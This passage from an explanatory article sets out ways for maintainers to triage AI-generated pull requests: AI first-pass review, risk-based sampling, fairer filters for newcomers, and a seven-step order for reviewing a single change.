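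Three in four maintainers in the Linux Foundation survey use AI tools to help check contributions. An AI reviewer can find faults in a change so that the author can fix them before a person reviews it. But it usually lacks information about what the maintainers want, so it is more useful for sending work back than for approving it.

A team can sample by risk, reading every change to payments or permissions but only a random sample of low-risk changes. This saves the most time, but some faults will get through. If 5% of documentation changes are faulty and a reviewer reads 20 at random, the chance of finding at least one faulty change is about 64%. Sampling suits a company's own agents better than strangers' code, because an attacker could disguise a harmful change as a harmless one. A program should assign each change to a risk group based on the files changed, not the author's description.

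An open-source project with too many requests would probably do best by limiting them, requiring a few pieces of evidence that a program can check, and having an AI review each request before a person reads it. A company whose staff supervise the agents doesn't need a limit as much and would benefit more from reviewing a sample.

### Keeping a way in for newcomers

The easiest filter is to look at who sent the change. In *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects*, an October 2026 post, Lamb gives priority to people who use the software, people who have contributed before, changes that other contributors have approved, and accounts more than a year old with a history on other projects. Lamb previously put new contributors first, but found that this kept longtime contributors waiting for weeks.

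The objection is that newcomers can't build a record if nobody reviews their work. Lamb acknowledges this, but expects motivated people to find a way to build one. Rahman and colleagues cite a study of 294 projects that already shows some sign of harm. The merge rate for one-time contributors was 18.18% lower than the researchers would have expected without AI-generated contributions. The study doesn't show whether newcomers' changes got worse or maintainers became less willing to review them.

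The survey suggests that it would be fairer to filter newcomers' requests by tests and replies to feedback than by account history. When respondents judged a newcomer's AI-written request, 82.4% gave a lot of weight to a professional response to feedback and 81.2% to evidence of testing, but only 23.4% to an active GitHub profile. Newcomers can add tests right away, even if their accounts are new. However, replies are less reliable than the survey suggests, because Lamb often receives what look like unedited AI answers within minutes. Asking about the person's own situation, such as which query failed and what they were trying to do, may reveal more than asking about the code.

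A project could also set aside a fixed amount of time each week for first-time contributors. That would protect regular contributors from long delays without closing the project to everyone else.

### An order of review for one change

A reviewer can save time by starting with the questions that could make the rest of the review unnecessary:

1. *Is it wanted?* Find the user or the problem behind the change, and check whether someone else has already solved it. If the project doesn't want the change, close it and give the reason in one sentence.
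2. *Is it small enough to read?* If not, ask the author to divide it or cut it down before anyone studies the code.
3. *Does it fix the cause?* Ask what caused the problem and why the fix belongs in that part of the program.
4. *Does the evidence show the difference?* Look at a test or example that gives one result on the old code and another on the new code, and confirm that the new result is the right one.
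5. *Does it fit the design?* Look for a special case where the project needs a general rule, and for code that repeats something the project already has.
6. *What could do the most harm?* Run an AI review, check its findings, then read the lines that affect permissions, payments, stored data or other people's code.
7. *Who will look after it?* Merge the change only if the author or a maintainer understands it well enough to repair it later.
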